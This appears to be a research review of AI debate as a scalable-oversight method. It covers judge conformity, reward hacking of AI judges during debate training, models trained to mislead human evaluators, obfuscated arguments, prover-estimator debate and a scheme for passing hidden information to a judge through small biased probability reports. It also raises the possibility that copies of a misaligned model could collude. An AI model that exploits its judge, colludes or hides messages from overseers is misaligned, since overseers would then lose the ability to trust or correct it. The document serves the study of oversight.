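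Voting needs no special explanation here. If three judges are each right with probability q and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = q²(3 − 2q)

In the experiments that supplied the voters, 58.6 percent of judges were right after the debate. With q = 0.586, the formula gives 62.8 percent, almost exactly the majority's accuracy. When q is below one half, as it was for these judges before the debate, the formula gives a panel lower accuracy than its members. Voting amplifies whatever tendency the judges already have, so adding it helps if the debate works but does harm if the debate misleads them.

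Discussion did not improve accuracy in one experiment, in which groups of two to four people talked for 3 to 10 minutes about the debate they had read. Before the discussion, 63.0 percent were right, and afterwards 62.2 percent were. Six people moved to the right answer and seven moved away from it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. At NeurIPS 2021, discussion among reviewers likewise hardly changed how well two committees agreed. In the debate experiment, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could see that people had become more confident without becoming more accurate.

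Panels of AI judges showed conformity more clearly. Each panel had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with true and false beliefs assigned by instruction. A judge who disagreed with the other two after the debate changed its answer during discussion in 25.1 percent of cases, compared with 8.2 percent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, the lone judge yielded to the majority in 53.8 percent of cases.

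Being outnumbered made a judge much more likely to switch. Lone judges who were right gave way 25.8 percent of the time, compared with 17.7 percent for lone judges who were wrong. In panels of seven, the figures for minority judges were 16.5 and 8.6 percent. The difference between right and wrong minorities was not significant, and the wrong judges may have stuck more closely to an instruction to believe something false. If the difference held up, discussion among copies of one model would favour errors.

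Requiring agreement lowered the accuracy of three-judge panels from 49.0 to 44.0 percent, a significant drop. The drop came from panels whose majority had been told to hold the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6 to 81.9 percent. About 4 percent of panels failed to agree, and the analysis counted them as wrong, so deadlock could explain much of the drop. A deadlocked panel may be more useful to an overseer than a wrong one, because the deadlock shows that someone should look again.

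When the seven judges came from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, while it slightly lowered the accuracy of panels made of copies. In mixed panels, wrong minorities gave way more often than right ones (27.8 against 11.1 percent). Different models are less likely to make the same mistake, which would explain the result. But Carro and colleagues also gave the judges in mixed panels different invented backgrounds, which may have contributed. They didn't test voting with mixed panels, so it's unclear whether the judges needed to talk.

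## Training AI debaters against a weaker judge

In the debate experiments so far, nobody has trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts. The original debate proposal depends on this training, and a debate that works at first may stop working once the debaters learn what wins. A conference author writes only a few rebuttals a year, to different reviewers, and rarely finds out which sentences helped, whereas a developer can train a model on many thousands of verdicts from the same judge.

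### How training finds a judge's weaknesses

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. If the reward is a judge's verdict, a confident bluff that convinces the judge earns the same reward as a sound argument that does.

Even a small advantage for bluffing can compound over training. Suppose a model bluffs in one answer in 1,000, and bluffing wins slightly more often, so that each update raises the odds of a bluff by 1 percent. After 1,000 updates, the odds are about 21,000 times as high, and the model bluffs in about 95 percent of its answers. Real training is less regular than this, but it can produce a misleading model without anyone intending it.

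Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Judge exploitation is reward hacking where the reward comes from a judge. RebuttalAgent, the rebuttal-writing model, showed slight signs of it.

### One advocate and no opponent

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to judge the results. As is common in RLHF, the reward during training came from a stand-in for human judgment. For the stories, the stand-in was a model of human preferences, either for this task or for chatbot answers in general. For the programs, it was whether the code passed the two simplest tests.

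Afterwards, 35 people judged answers about stories. They had three minutes for each answer and could refer to the story. Ten students judged programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
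| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained, the judges approved more of their answers, but the models were barely more accurate. The judges weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs than before.

Later work casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and found that it cut off the stories so early that 86 to 88 percent of the questions became unanswerable. The models that supplied the reward never saw the stories, so they could not check whether an answer was correct.

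Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, this time giving both models the full story and using a newer model that could fit it. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, with no sign of reward hacking. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking didn't return, so the missing text alone can't explain the hacking. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. About a third of the programming problems were also missing part of their text.

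The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it shows what can happen when a reward cannot track the truth. That is a real possibility when a weaker judge oversees a more capable system.

### Two debaters with assigned sides

A bluff that works on a judge may fail once an opponent answers it. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. They assigned one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they first trained on human verdicts. Without that training, it agreed with a consultant who argued without an opponent 72 percent of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

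The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate existing debates (p < 0.000001). Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants. The judge's approval of them rose from 36 to about 50 percent but its accuracy didn't improve, so the consultants had learned to persuade the judge without helping it correct its mistakes.

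After training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while consultants quoted 70 percent less, though the consultants' figure varied a lot. The researchers then tested both with a second judge that they had not used in training. The debaters that won most often with the first judge also won most often with the second, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the first judge's quirks.

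Most of the benefit of debate seems to have come from giving the judge a case for each side, rather than from the opponent's replies. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right 77 percent of the time with debates, 75 percent with two consultants who argued opposite sides without seeing each other's arguments, and 68 percent with one consultant. Debates with a single round, in which nobody could reply, worked as well as debates with two.

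### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Zachary Kenton, who led the 2024 study of untrained debaters with weaker AI judges, has since led a study of what training adds. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used mathematics problems similar to those in a hard American school competition. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Each debate had three steps:

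1. A solver wrote a solution and gave a final answer.
2. A critic read the solution and wrote a short critique.
3. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If a share r of the votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was r and the critic's was 1 − r.

One model, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family, learned both roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers kept fixed during training. It solved 66.7 percent of the held-out problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that accuracy but soon exceeded it. For comparison, the researchers also trained a solver without a critic. They trained another using the correct answers as its reward, to show roughly how far training could go.

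Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6 percent without a critic, 74.7 percent with one and 77.3 percent with the correct answers as the reward. The critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The 2-point gain is modest, and its statistical certainty is lower than the 99.9 percent reported in the paper, because Kenton and colleagues treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, as they acknowledge.

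After accuracy peaked, it fell in training without a critic, even as the judge's approval kept rising, but it levelled off near its highest point when there was a critic. These later results matter more because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The researchers measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

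MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge approved and rejected, respectively, and TN and FP are the numbers of wrong solutions that it rejected and approved. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. As with the predictions of score changes at ACL, plain accuracy would make a judge that always gave the most common verdict look better than it was. The judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic but held up for much longer with one.

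Skill at winning approval also carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. The model did much better on its training problems than on held-out ones when it was rewarded for correct answers, but the gap was smaller when the reward came from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a model can exploit the same weaknesses in a judge on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few exploitable cases in training could affect a model's behavior well beyond those cases.

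Training rewards overrode the models' instructions. In one version, the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to argue against almost everything. In another, they told the solver to give wrong answers, but training brought its accuracy back to roughly the usual peak, apparently because being right was the easier way to win. Instructing a model to give wrong answers is a mild form of misalignment, though, and a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to retrain.

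The critic also had to learn alongside the solver. In preliminary runs, a critic that never changed was no better than no critic. Exploitation of the judge came faster when it chose the better of two solutions than when it saw only one.

In a further test, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. They also let the solver reply to the critique, as an author does in a rebuttal. The weakened judge was most reliable with both a critique and a rebuttal, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with neither. With a rebuttal, the solver was nearly as accurate under the weakened judge as it was under the normal judge without one. Under the normal judge, adding a rebuttal made no difference. The exchanges were unimpressive, as both sides came to rely on forceful language and the critic made false claims about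 the solution.

### Restricting the critic

These results depend on limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, which the researchers enforced with instructions and a penalty. The critic could still reason privately at any length. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

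Kenton and colleagues think "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They base this on current models and one kind of task, so a stronger judge or different rules might change the result. But in their experiments, an opponent was not enough to protect the judge, because the opponent could exploit the judge too.

Training typically compares several attempts at the same problem, so the solver learns from the gap between the judge's approval rates for correct and wrong solutions. If the judge approves 90 percent of correct solutions and 50 percent of wrong ones, the gap is 40 points. If the critic can get every solution rejected, the gap is zero and training no longer rewards the solver for being right. The judge tended to favour long critiques, so limiting their length helped by taking this advantage away from the critic.

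The limit also stops the critic from explaining subtle errors. In 150 words, a critic can point out a wrong sign but may not be able to show why a plausible step fails in a special case. NeurIPS gives authors about ten times as much space to answer each review. A weak judge is more likely to miss the errors that take longest to explain, so the limit may do the most harm with those errors. Accuracy was similar with all three limits, but this doesn't show how much a longer, honest critique could have helped.

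Even a critic that recognises an error may struggle to convince the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the correct answers. It learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When the researchers instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too reluctant to change its first assessment.

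Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a similar solver and critic on easier mathematics problems, but the results were less encouraging for the judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and this exploitation got worse. Carro and colleagues likewise report both the gain in accuracy and the exploitation, and describe preventing the exploitation as an open challenge.

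A solver can improve while its judge gets worse. Suppose the critic's tactics leave the judge approving only 40 percent of correct solutions and 10 percent of wrong ones. The judge is still 30 percentage points more likely to approve a correct solution than a wrong one, so its verdicts could still be useful for training the solver. But anyone who used those verdicts to decide which answers to accept would reject 60 percent of the correct ones.

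Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a dishonest critic because they care about whether the solver's first answer is right, and that answer is the only part of the debate the developer keeps after training. But the solver and critic are the same model, and the experiments didn't test whether rewarding it for misleading a judge makes it more deceptive elsewhere. The argument also assumes that both sides are trying to win. Two copies of a misaligned model could instead work together to fool the judge.

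### Arguments too long to check

An advocate may also win with an argument that nobody can check. In *Debate update* (2020), Beth Barnes described experiments with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The honest opponent may know that the argument is wrong and still lose, because winning requires pointing to the error. A reviewer who doubts a sixty-page proof but can't find the faulty line is in a similar position.

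*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Let x be the product of two very large primes. A dishonest debater says x is prime, splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The opponent can run a quick test that shows x isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time.

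If we consider only possible factors up to the square root of x, exactly one of the ten claims is false. The opponent has to guess which one, and the dishonest debater then splits the range the opponent picked into ten more. After ten rounds, the chance that the opponent has picked the false claim every time is one in ten billion. In this example the judge could run the quick test too, but in harder cases the opponent's reasons for doubt may be just as difficult to check.

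### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the error. It works as follows:

1. A prover makes a claim and splits it into a few subclaims.
2. An estimator says how likely the subclaims are to be true, both separately and in combination.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
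4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and they repeat the process until they reach a question that a person can answer directly.

The prover earns a reward for catching the estimator's mistakes, and the estimator loses the same amount. Leaving out a factor that makes later rounds count for more, the reward in each round is

s × (outcome − p)

where p is the estimator's probability for the claim and s is 1 if the prover called it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The outcome is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. The human's answer decides this in the last round, and before that it comes from the estimator's own probabilities for the next set of subclaims. If p = 0.9 is accurate, a prover who says "too low" gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the rest of the time, for an average of zero.

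In the prime number example, the estimator can give each of the ten ranges a 90 percent chance of containing no factor. Its estimates can also include that exactly one range contains a factor, so it can reject the claim that x is prime. The estimator only has to be accurate about its own uncertainty, because the prover can't locate the factor either and so can't reliably exploit any of the ten probabilities.

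The guarantee assumes that an honest prover can answer every subclaim it uses and that the final human answers are right. It also assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ.

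Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. A proof with 1,000 essential steps is much less stable, with a ρ of 1,000, because it could be certain to contain an error even if each step had only a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. This sacrifices some true conclusions to avoid accepting false ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

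The protocol can also require many debates and a lot of computation. An honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, this is 1/4,096, so training would need on the order of a thousand debates to get a useful signal. In the proof, the estimator's computation also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

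Finally, the theory assumes that training reaches a point where the estimator responds almost as well as possible to the prover. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in both roles, using questions about long stories. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator's probabilities didn't reliably improve. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach. The models' small size could also explain the failure, since they struggled with the stories. Training failed even without deliberate attempts to hide errors, so the experiment couldn't test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

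## What carries over to oversight, and how to test a scheme

The studies so far differ in who argued, whether anyone argued back, whether anyone knew the right answer and whether the judges could see each other's views.

| Case | Who argued | Opponent | Right answer known | Judges saw each other's views | What moved the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2018 rebuttals | Authors, once | No | No | Yes | Mainly the gap to the other reviewers' scores |
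| ICLR 2025 rebuttals | Authors, over several turns | No | No | Yes | Probably both authors and other reviewers, nearly always upwards |
| NeurIPS 2021, two committees | Authors, to each committee | No | No | Only within a committee | Unclear, and the committees agreed hardly more at the end |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues, invented scores | Nobody | No | No | They saw invented scores | The scores alone |
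| Liu and colleagues, frozen figure | Nobody | No | Yes, from a control group | No | The corrected figure |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | One AI consultant | No | Yes | No | The consultant's case, right or wrong |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | Two AI debaters | Yes | Yes | No | The right side's case more often than the wrong side's |
| Carro and colleagues, panels of one AI model | The judges themselves, after a debate | Other judges | Yes | Yes | The majority's view |
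| Kenton and colleagues, training | An AI solver trained on the judge's verdicts | In some runs | Yes | No | Without a critic, increasingly the judge's own weaknesses |

Judges who could see each other's views tended to converge, even when nobody had given them a reason to. When judges heard a single advocate, they often moved towards that advocate's position, and many did so when the advocate was wrong.

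Judges varied in how easily they changed their minds. Most ICLR reviewers kept their scores, while several language models dropped right answers when told, without any argument, that they were wrong. Discussion among judges seemed to help at a small algorithms symposium and in panels of different AI models, but not at NeurIPS or among people who had read the same debate.

### How oversight differs from peer review

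Reviewers usually know the field and have the whole paper, so they should be harder to mislead than most judges. However, Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 survey at PLDI, a programming languages conference, in which only 41 percent of authors agreed that their reviewers had sufficient expertise. An overseer of a very capable AI system, by contrast, may be unable to check its claims at all.

AI advocates may also be more persuasive than authors. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) had people rate their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, then have a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader. Ordinary human persuaders shifted these ratings by an average of 4.7 points, and the AI shifted them by 8.2 points more. The AI also beat the most persuasive laypeople, selected through a four-round tournament, by 5.6 points. These policy questions have no agreed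 right answer, so the experiment measured persuasion, not correction. Training an AI advocate against the judge could widen its advantage.

Other differences could make oversight work better than rebuttals do. ICLR authors can improve the paper while they argue, but in most oversight experiments the answer stays fixed, so any change in the verdict means the judge has changed its mind about the same answer. If an AI system can revise its work during the exchange, the developer has to score the judge's verdict on each version separately.

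Conferences also have limited places, so papers whose scores rise displace others. According to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, the share of top papers that lose their place would fall by about half if ICLR accepted the top 50 percent instead of the top 30. An overseer can approve every correct answer, so a persuasive answer doesn't have to displace a better one. But training usually compares a model's answers with one another, which brings back some of this competition.

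Finally, reviewers judge rebuttals to their own objections. This gives them a reason to resist good and bad rebuttals alike, so it probably lowers both c and m. A developer can avoid the problem by having one model or person raise the objections and another decide whether the answers are good enough.

The rebuttal data is therefore a poor basis for predicting how often an AI advocate would persuade a judge. It is more useful for predicting how judges influence each other, because that depends much less on who the advocate is.

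### Recording first verdicts and keeping judges apart

Developers should record each judge's verdict before the exchange begins, since they can't separate c from m without it.

Recording a judge's first verdict takes little effort, but it may make the judge defend that verdict. Keeping first verdicts private should reduce the pressure on people to look consistent. With an AI judge, the developer can hide the first answer from the judge, but when researchers tried this with Gemma, it gave opposing advice far too much weight. A safer option, which Liu and colleagues used, is to compare judges who committed to an answer with judges who saw the exchange from the start, though this requires twice as many judges.

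Judges can also record how confident they are. In the debates that Carro and colleagues ran with people, 61.3 percent of a pooled group of judges were right afterwards. That rose to 74.0 percent among judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, and 75.0 percent among those who rated it at 85 or more. A developer could accept the confident verdicts and send the other cases for further review. But only 27.6 percent of verdicts reached the higher threshold, and a quarter of those were wrong. The method would probably work worse with a single advocate, a setup called consultancy, since it raised people's confidence without making them more accurate.

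Judges should also commit to a verdict before they see anyone else's. The biomedical competition, which used invented scores, showed that seeing numbers alone can sway an expert. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, voting by people who had never met gave a more accurate verdict than a typical individual, and discussion did not improve accuracy. But judges who never talk can't tell each other about a flaw that only one of them has noticed. Gao and colleagues would leave such flaws to the area chair, who sees all the reviews.

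A scheme can also collect separate verdicts first and then let the judges exchange reasons. Keeping the verdicts from before and after the discussion would show whether it helped. Whether discussion helps may depend on who takes part. In one condition, Carro and colleagues had each person discuss a debate with two AI models that argued for opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

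### What an opponent can and can't fix

The strongest evidence for adding an opponent is that it protects judges who are already right. In both studies that recorded people's first answers, consultants misled these judges at least twice as often as debates did. An opponent requires more computation and gives the judge more to read. It may also learn to exploit the judge, which is why Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of its critiques.

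Judges can respond to how a side argues as well as to what it says, even when an opponent argues back. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested this with detective stories. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, only one of whom was guilty, and each of 369 people judged one debate. In most debates, the researchers gave one side a manipulative style that relied on extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring on information presented early. That side accused the guilty suspect in half of these debates.

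The manipulative styles moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant by itself. The researchers kept only versions that had moved at least one of six AI judges, so an ordinary debater's style would probably matter less. But training on a judge's verdicts also selects for whatever moves the judge, so a trained debater could end up with a similar style.

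Judges who correctly identified the manipulative side had chosen it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for judges who did not. This difference might mean that warning judges would help, or it might reflect the order of the questions. Judges answered the question about bias after giving their verdicts, and people may find it easier to see bias in a side they have already rejected.

Judges chose the right side 63 percent of the time when it spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, because the researchers used only four stories and kept the order fixed within each one. The two stories in which the right side spoke first may have been easier. A developer can separate the two explanations by running every case in both orders, which requires a second set of verdicts.

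### Cooperation instead of opposition

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose having the two AI systems settle their disagreement instead of trying to beat each other. The method starts with a question on which two strong models have given different answers. In each turn, both models do the following:

1. They read each other's argument and look for the crux, meaning the specific claim or step on which they disagree.
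2. They reconsider how likely each answer is.
3. They keep their own answer or adopt the other model's.

They stop when they agree, or after five turns. A weaker model then reads the discussion and gives the verdict.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, using two pairs of strong models and two weak judges. Exactly one model in each pair had the right answer at first. The judges averaged 62.1 percent accuracy with this method and 49.2 percent with debate, a gain of 12.9 points. The gain was 21.3 points for one pair of models but only 4.3 for the other.

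Debate is a weak comparison here because the judges were more accurate without it. When they read arguments that the two models wrote without interacting, they were right 57.0 percent of the time. The better model in each pair was right 64.6 percent of the time by itself. A developer who knew which model was usually better could have scored slightly higher by always accepting its answer.

The judge also contributed very little. In the cases where Jiang and colleagues report its choices, the models agreed 607 times, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of them. The method therefore moves most of the judging to the models. Readers can use the published shares of each model's actions to calculate how often per turn it gave up a wrong answer and how often it gave up a right one.

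| Model | Adopted the other answer when wrong | Adopted the other answer when right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% |
| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% |

GPT-4o conceded almost every time, so its agreement was no evidence of which answer was right. Kimi K2 Thinking was much more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one, and its pairing with GLM-4.6 had the larger gain. Cooperation seems to work when the models concede for good reasons, but the judge can't tell from the agreement alone whether they did.

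Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow their instructions, and say that debate would be about as vulnerable as this method if the models were dishonest. That may understate the risk, because a dishonest model that persuades its partner in this method removes the only objection the judge would have seen. In a debate, an honest model keeps objecting until the end. A developer could reduce the risk by showing the judge both models' original answers and which model changed sides, or by sending some agreed answers to a separate critic.

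The method also helped less with stronger judges. With one pair of models, it beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges but trailed by about 3 points for stronger ones. It may therefore suit cases in which the judge can't follow the arguments and the developer has good reason to trust the models, though such cases may be rare.

### Checkable claims and unanswered points

Judges seem to do better when they can check something, as reviewers could with the corrected figure in the anchoring trial. In the detective debates, 242 people explained their verdicts. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who focused on things like motive or opportunity. But this doesn't show that telling judges to look for physical evidence would help, since some stories may have had clearer evidence than others.

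A scheme can have the advocates reduce each dispute to a claim that the judge can test, such as whether a program fails on a particular input. Finding the crux of a disagreement and prover-estimator debate are both versions of this. But somebody has to run the tests, and some disputes don't reduce to a short test. A judge may also give too much weight to whatever is easy to test. An advocate could exploit this by winning several small factual points while avoiding the one that matters.

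*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* suggests adapting checklists proposed for courtroom judges. Before giving a verdict, the debate judge would assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments. Nobody has yet tested this in AI debate.

A list of objections would at least keep them from being dropped without an answer, as many were in *LLM-REVal*. A scheme could number the objections, mark each one as answered, conceded or open, and require the judge to address the open ones before approving anything.

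However, a fluent but wrong reply still counts as an answer. If open points count against an advocate, a critic trained to win might well pad the list with weak objections. Limiting the number of objections would help, but it could leave out a real one. Promises should stay listed as open until someone has checked the result, because advocates, like ICLR authors, may not keep them.

### Keeping the minority's objections

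A lone judge who disagrees may be mistaken or may be the only one who found the problem. If the panel has to agree, the lone judge may give way, as AI judges often did, and the final verdict then doesn't show that anyone disagreed.

Carro and colleagues found that lone judges who changed their answers had been only slightly less confident beforehand than those who didn't (77.8 versus 80.8 out of 100). Lone judges with a true general belief were also more confident than those with a false one, yet they changed their answers more often. A developer therefore can't rely on confident judges to maintain an important objection, and should record it before any discussion.

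The final decision-maker could then see every objection that still stands and the reasons for it. A concrete objection, such as an incorrect step in a proof, could block approval until someone has checked it, even if every other judge is satisfied. Letting any low score block approval would create a lot of extra work, because lone low reviews are common at ICLR and many may be ordinary disagreement. Requiring a specific, checkable reason would reduce the number of blocks, but it would also prevent a judge who senses that an argument is wrong but can't say where from blocking approval.

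### Right verdicts with a hidden message

An advocate can help a judge reach the right verdict and still influence what the judge believes about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of an AI system that correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, choosing evidence that also suggests poor maintenance was the cause. The judge correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe but also forms a belief about maintenance that nobody has examined.

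Framing of this kind motivates the paper, but its mathematical results cover only how much hidden information can pass through a debate. In the model, a debater reports the probability of each step in a long computation. An opponent can challenge any report, and the judge checks only the one in dispute. To send a hidden yes or no, the debater raises every reported probability by a small amount Δ for yes and lowers it by Δ for no. If Δ is small enough, no single report is worth challenging.

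Holland and colleagues prove that over T rounds the information the judge receives grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the whole message has come through. A debater who makes the nudges half as large therefore needs about four times as many rounds to convey the same amount. The proof that small nudges don't affect the verdict covers only Δ below 1/2,400, and nudges that small could take millions of rounds to reveal much. The result is therefore more a warning about very long transcripts than about a short debate between two chatbots.

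As a defence, they also propose letting the opponent challenge the average error over the last N reports, as well as any single report. Random errors mostly cancel out in an average, but nudges in the same direction don't, so the smallest shift the judge can detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Averaging 100 reports makes the check ten times as sensitive. But the judge then has to estimate the true probability for every report in that window instead of just one.

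The theory measures how much information reaches the judge, not whether that information is true, so it can't show whether people would be misled. Experiments could test whether advocates leave judges with a false impression by asking the judges about something the debate wasn't supposed to settle. Carro and colleagues used a similar design for a different purpose. After a debate, 89 people answered a question about another aspect of the same topic, and 58.4 percent were right, which was not significantly better than chance.

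### A test with planted cases

A developer can measure c and m by planting cases with known answers among judges' ordinary work. Some would be correct, and others would contain a deliberate error, such as a wrong figure in a report or a bug in a program. Suppose 200 cases are planted, each with a different judge. Each judge gives a verdict, hears the exchange and then gives a second verdict.

| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Total |
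|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 102 | 18 | 120 |
| Wrong at first | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Total | 134 | 66 | 200 |

Here c is 32/80, or 0.40, and m is 18/120, or 0.15. Accuracy rises from 60 to 67 percent.

McNemar's test can show whether this gain could be chance. It uses only the 50 verdicts that changed. If the exchange made judges no more or less accurate, a changed verdict would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and we'd expect about 25 of each. The test statistic is

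(32 − 18)² / (32 + 18) = 3.92

which gives a p-value of about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. An exact calculation, which is safer with so few changes, gives 0.065. So 200 cases barely suffice by one method and fall short by the other. If the true rates were exactly those in the table, a repeat of the test would give a significant result only about half of the time. For an 80 percent chance, the developer would need about 400 cases.

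The test also assumes that the verdicts are independent. If 20 people judge ten cases each, one gullible person can affect ten verdicts, so the p-value understates the uncertainty. The same problem arises when judges discuss a case or are copies of one AI model.

### A control group that hears no argument

Some judges would change their minds even without an argument, as some ACL reviewers did without a rebuttal. A test therefore needs a control group of judges who look at the same kind of case again for about as long, but see no argument.

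Suppose the control group also has 200 cases, 120 of them right at first, and that reconsidering alone corrects 16 wrong verdicts and makes 12 right ones wrong. Accuracy then rises from 60 to 62 percent, so the argument accounts for 5 of the 7 points. With groups of this size, the 95 percent interval for that effect would run from about −4 to +14 points. Measuring a 5-point effect reliably would take around 1,200 cases in each group. A small pilot is enough to detect a scheme that does serious harm, but not to establish that a modest benefit comes from the arguments.

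### When the advocate is wrong

An average over all cases can hide the result that matters most for safety. Suppose the scheme in the first table has a single advocate, who argues for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the other half. Suppose also that judges start equally accurate in both halves and only switch towards the advocate's answer.

| | Right at first | Changed verdicts | Right afterwards |
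|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate right (100 cases) | 60 | 32 of 40 wrong judges corrected | 92 |
| Advocate wrong (100 cases) | 60 | 18 of 60 right judges misled | 42 |
| All 200 cases | 120 | 50 | 134 |

The overall accuracy of 67 percent is an average of 92 percent with an honest advocate and 42 percent with a dishonest one. The overall m of 0.15 also understates how easily judges are talked out of a right answer, because half of the judges who started out right never heard an argument against their answer. Among those who did, 30 percent changed their answer. A developer worried about deceptive AI should judge the scheme by the second row, where the advocate is dishonest.

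*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tests for a "truth advantage", meaning that AI assistants persuade people more often when their claims are true. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability while an assistant tried to persuade them. The study also randomly varied how helpful the assistant was in the opening questions, to test whether a good record makes it easier to deceive people later. A test of oversight could copy this by having an advocate be honest in many cases before it lies.

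In a debate, one side is always wrong, so this split doesn't apply. The developer can instead report results separately for cases where the wrong side had the stronger model, spoke first or wrote more.

### From planted cases to real ones

With c at 0.40 and m at 0.15, accuracy stays the same if about 73 percent of judges were right beforehand. If 90 percent were right beforehand, the same rates would lower accuracy to 80.5 percent. Planted cases should therefore be about as difficult as the real ones, or the developer should report results for easy and hard cases separately.

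The choice of errors matters too, because researchers tend to plant errors they can describe and verify, whereas a deceptive system would choose the ones its judge is least likely to catch. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their assigned statements test average rather than worst-case performance. A harder test would let the advocate choose which false answer to defend after seeing how the judge had responded to others.

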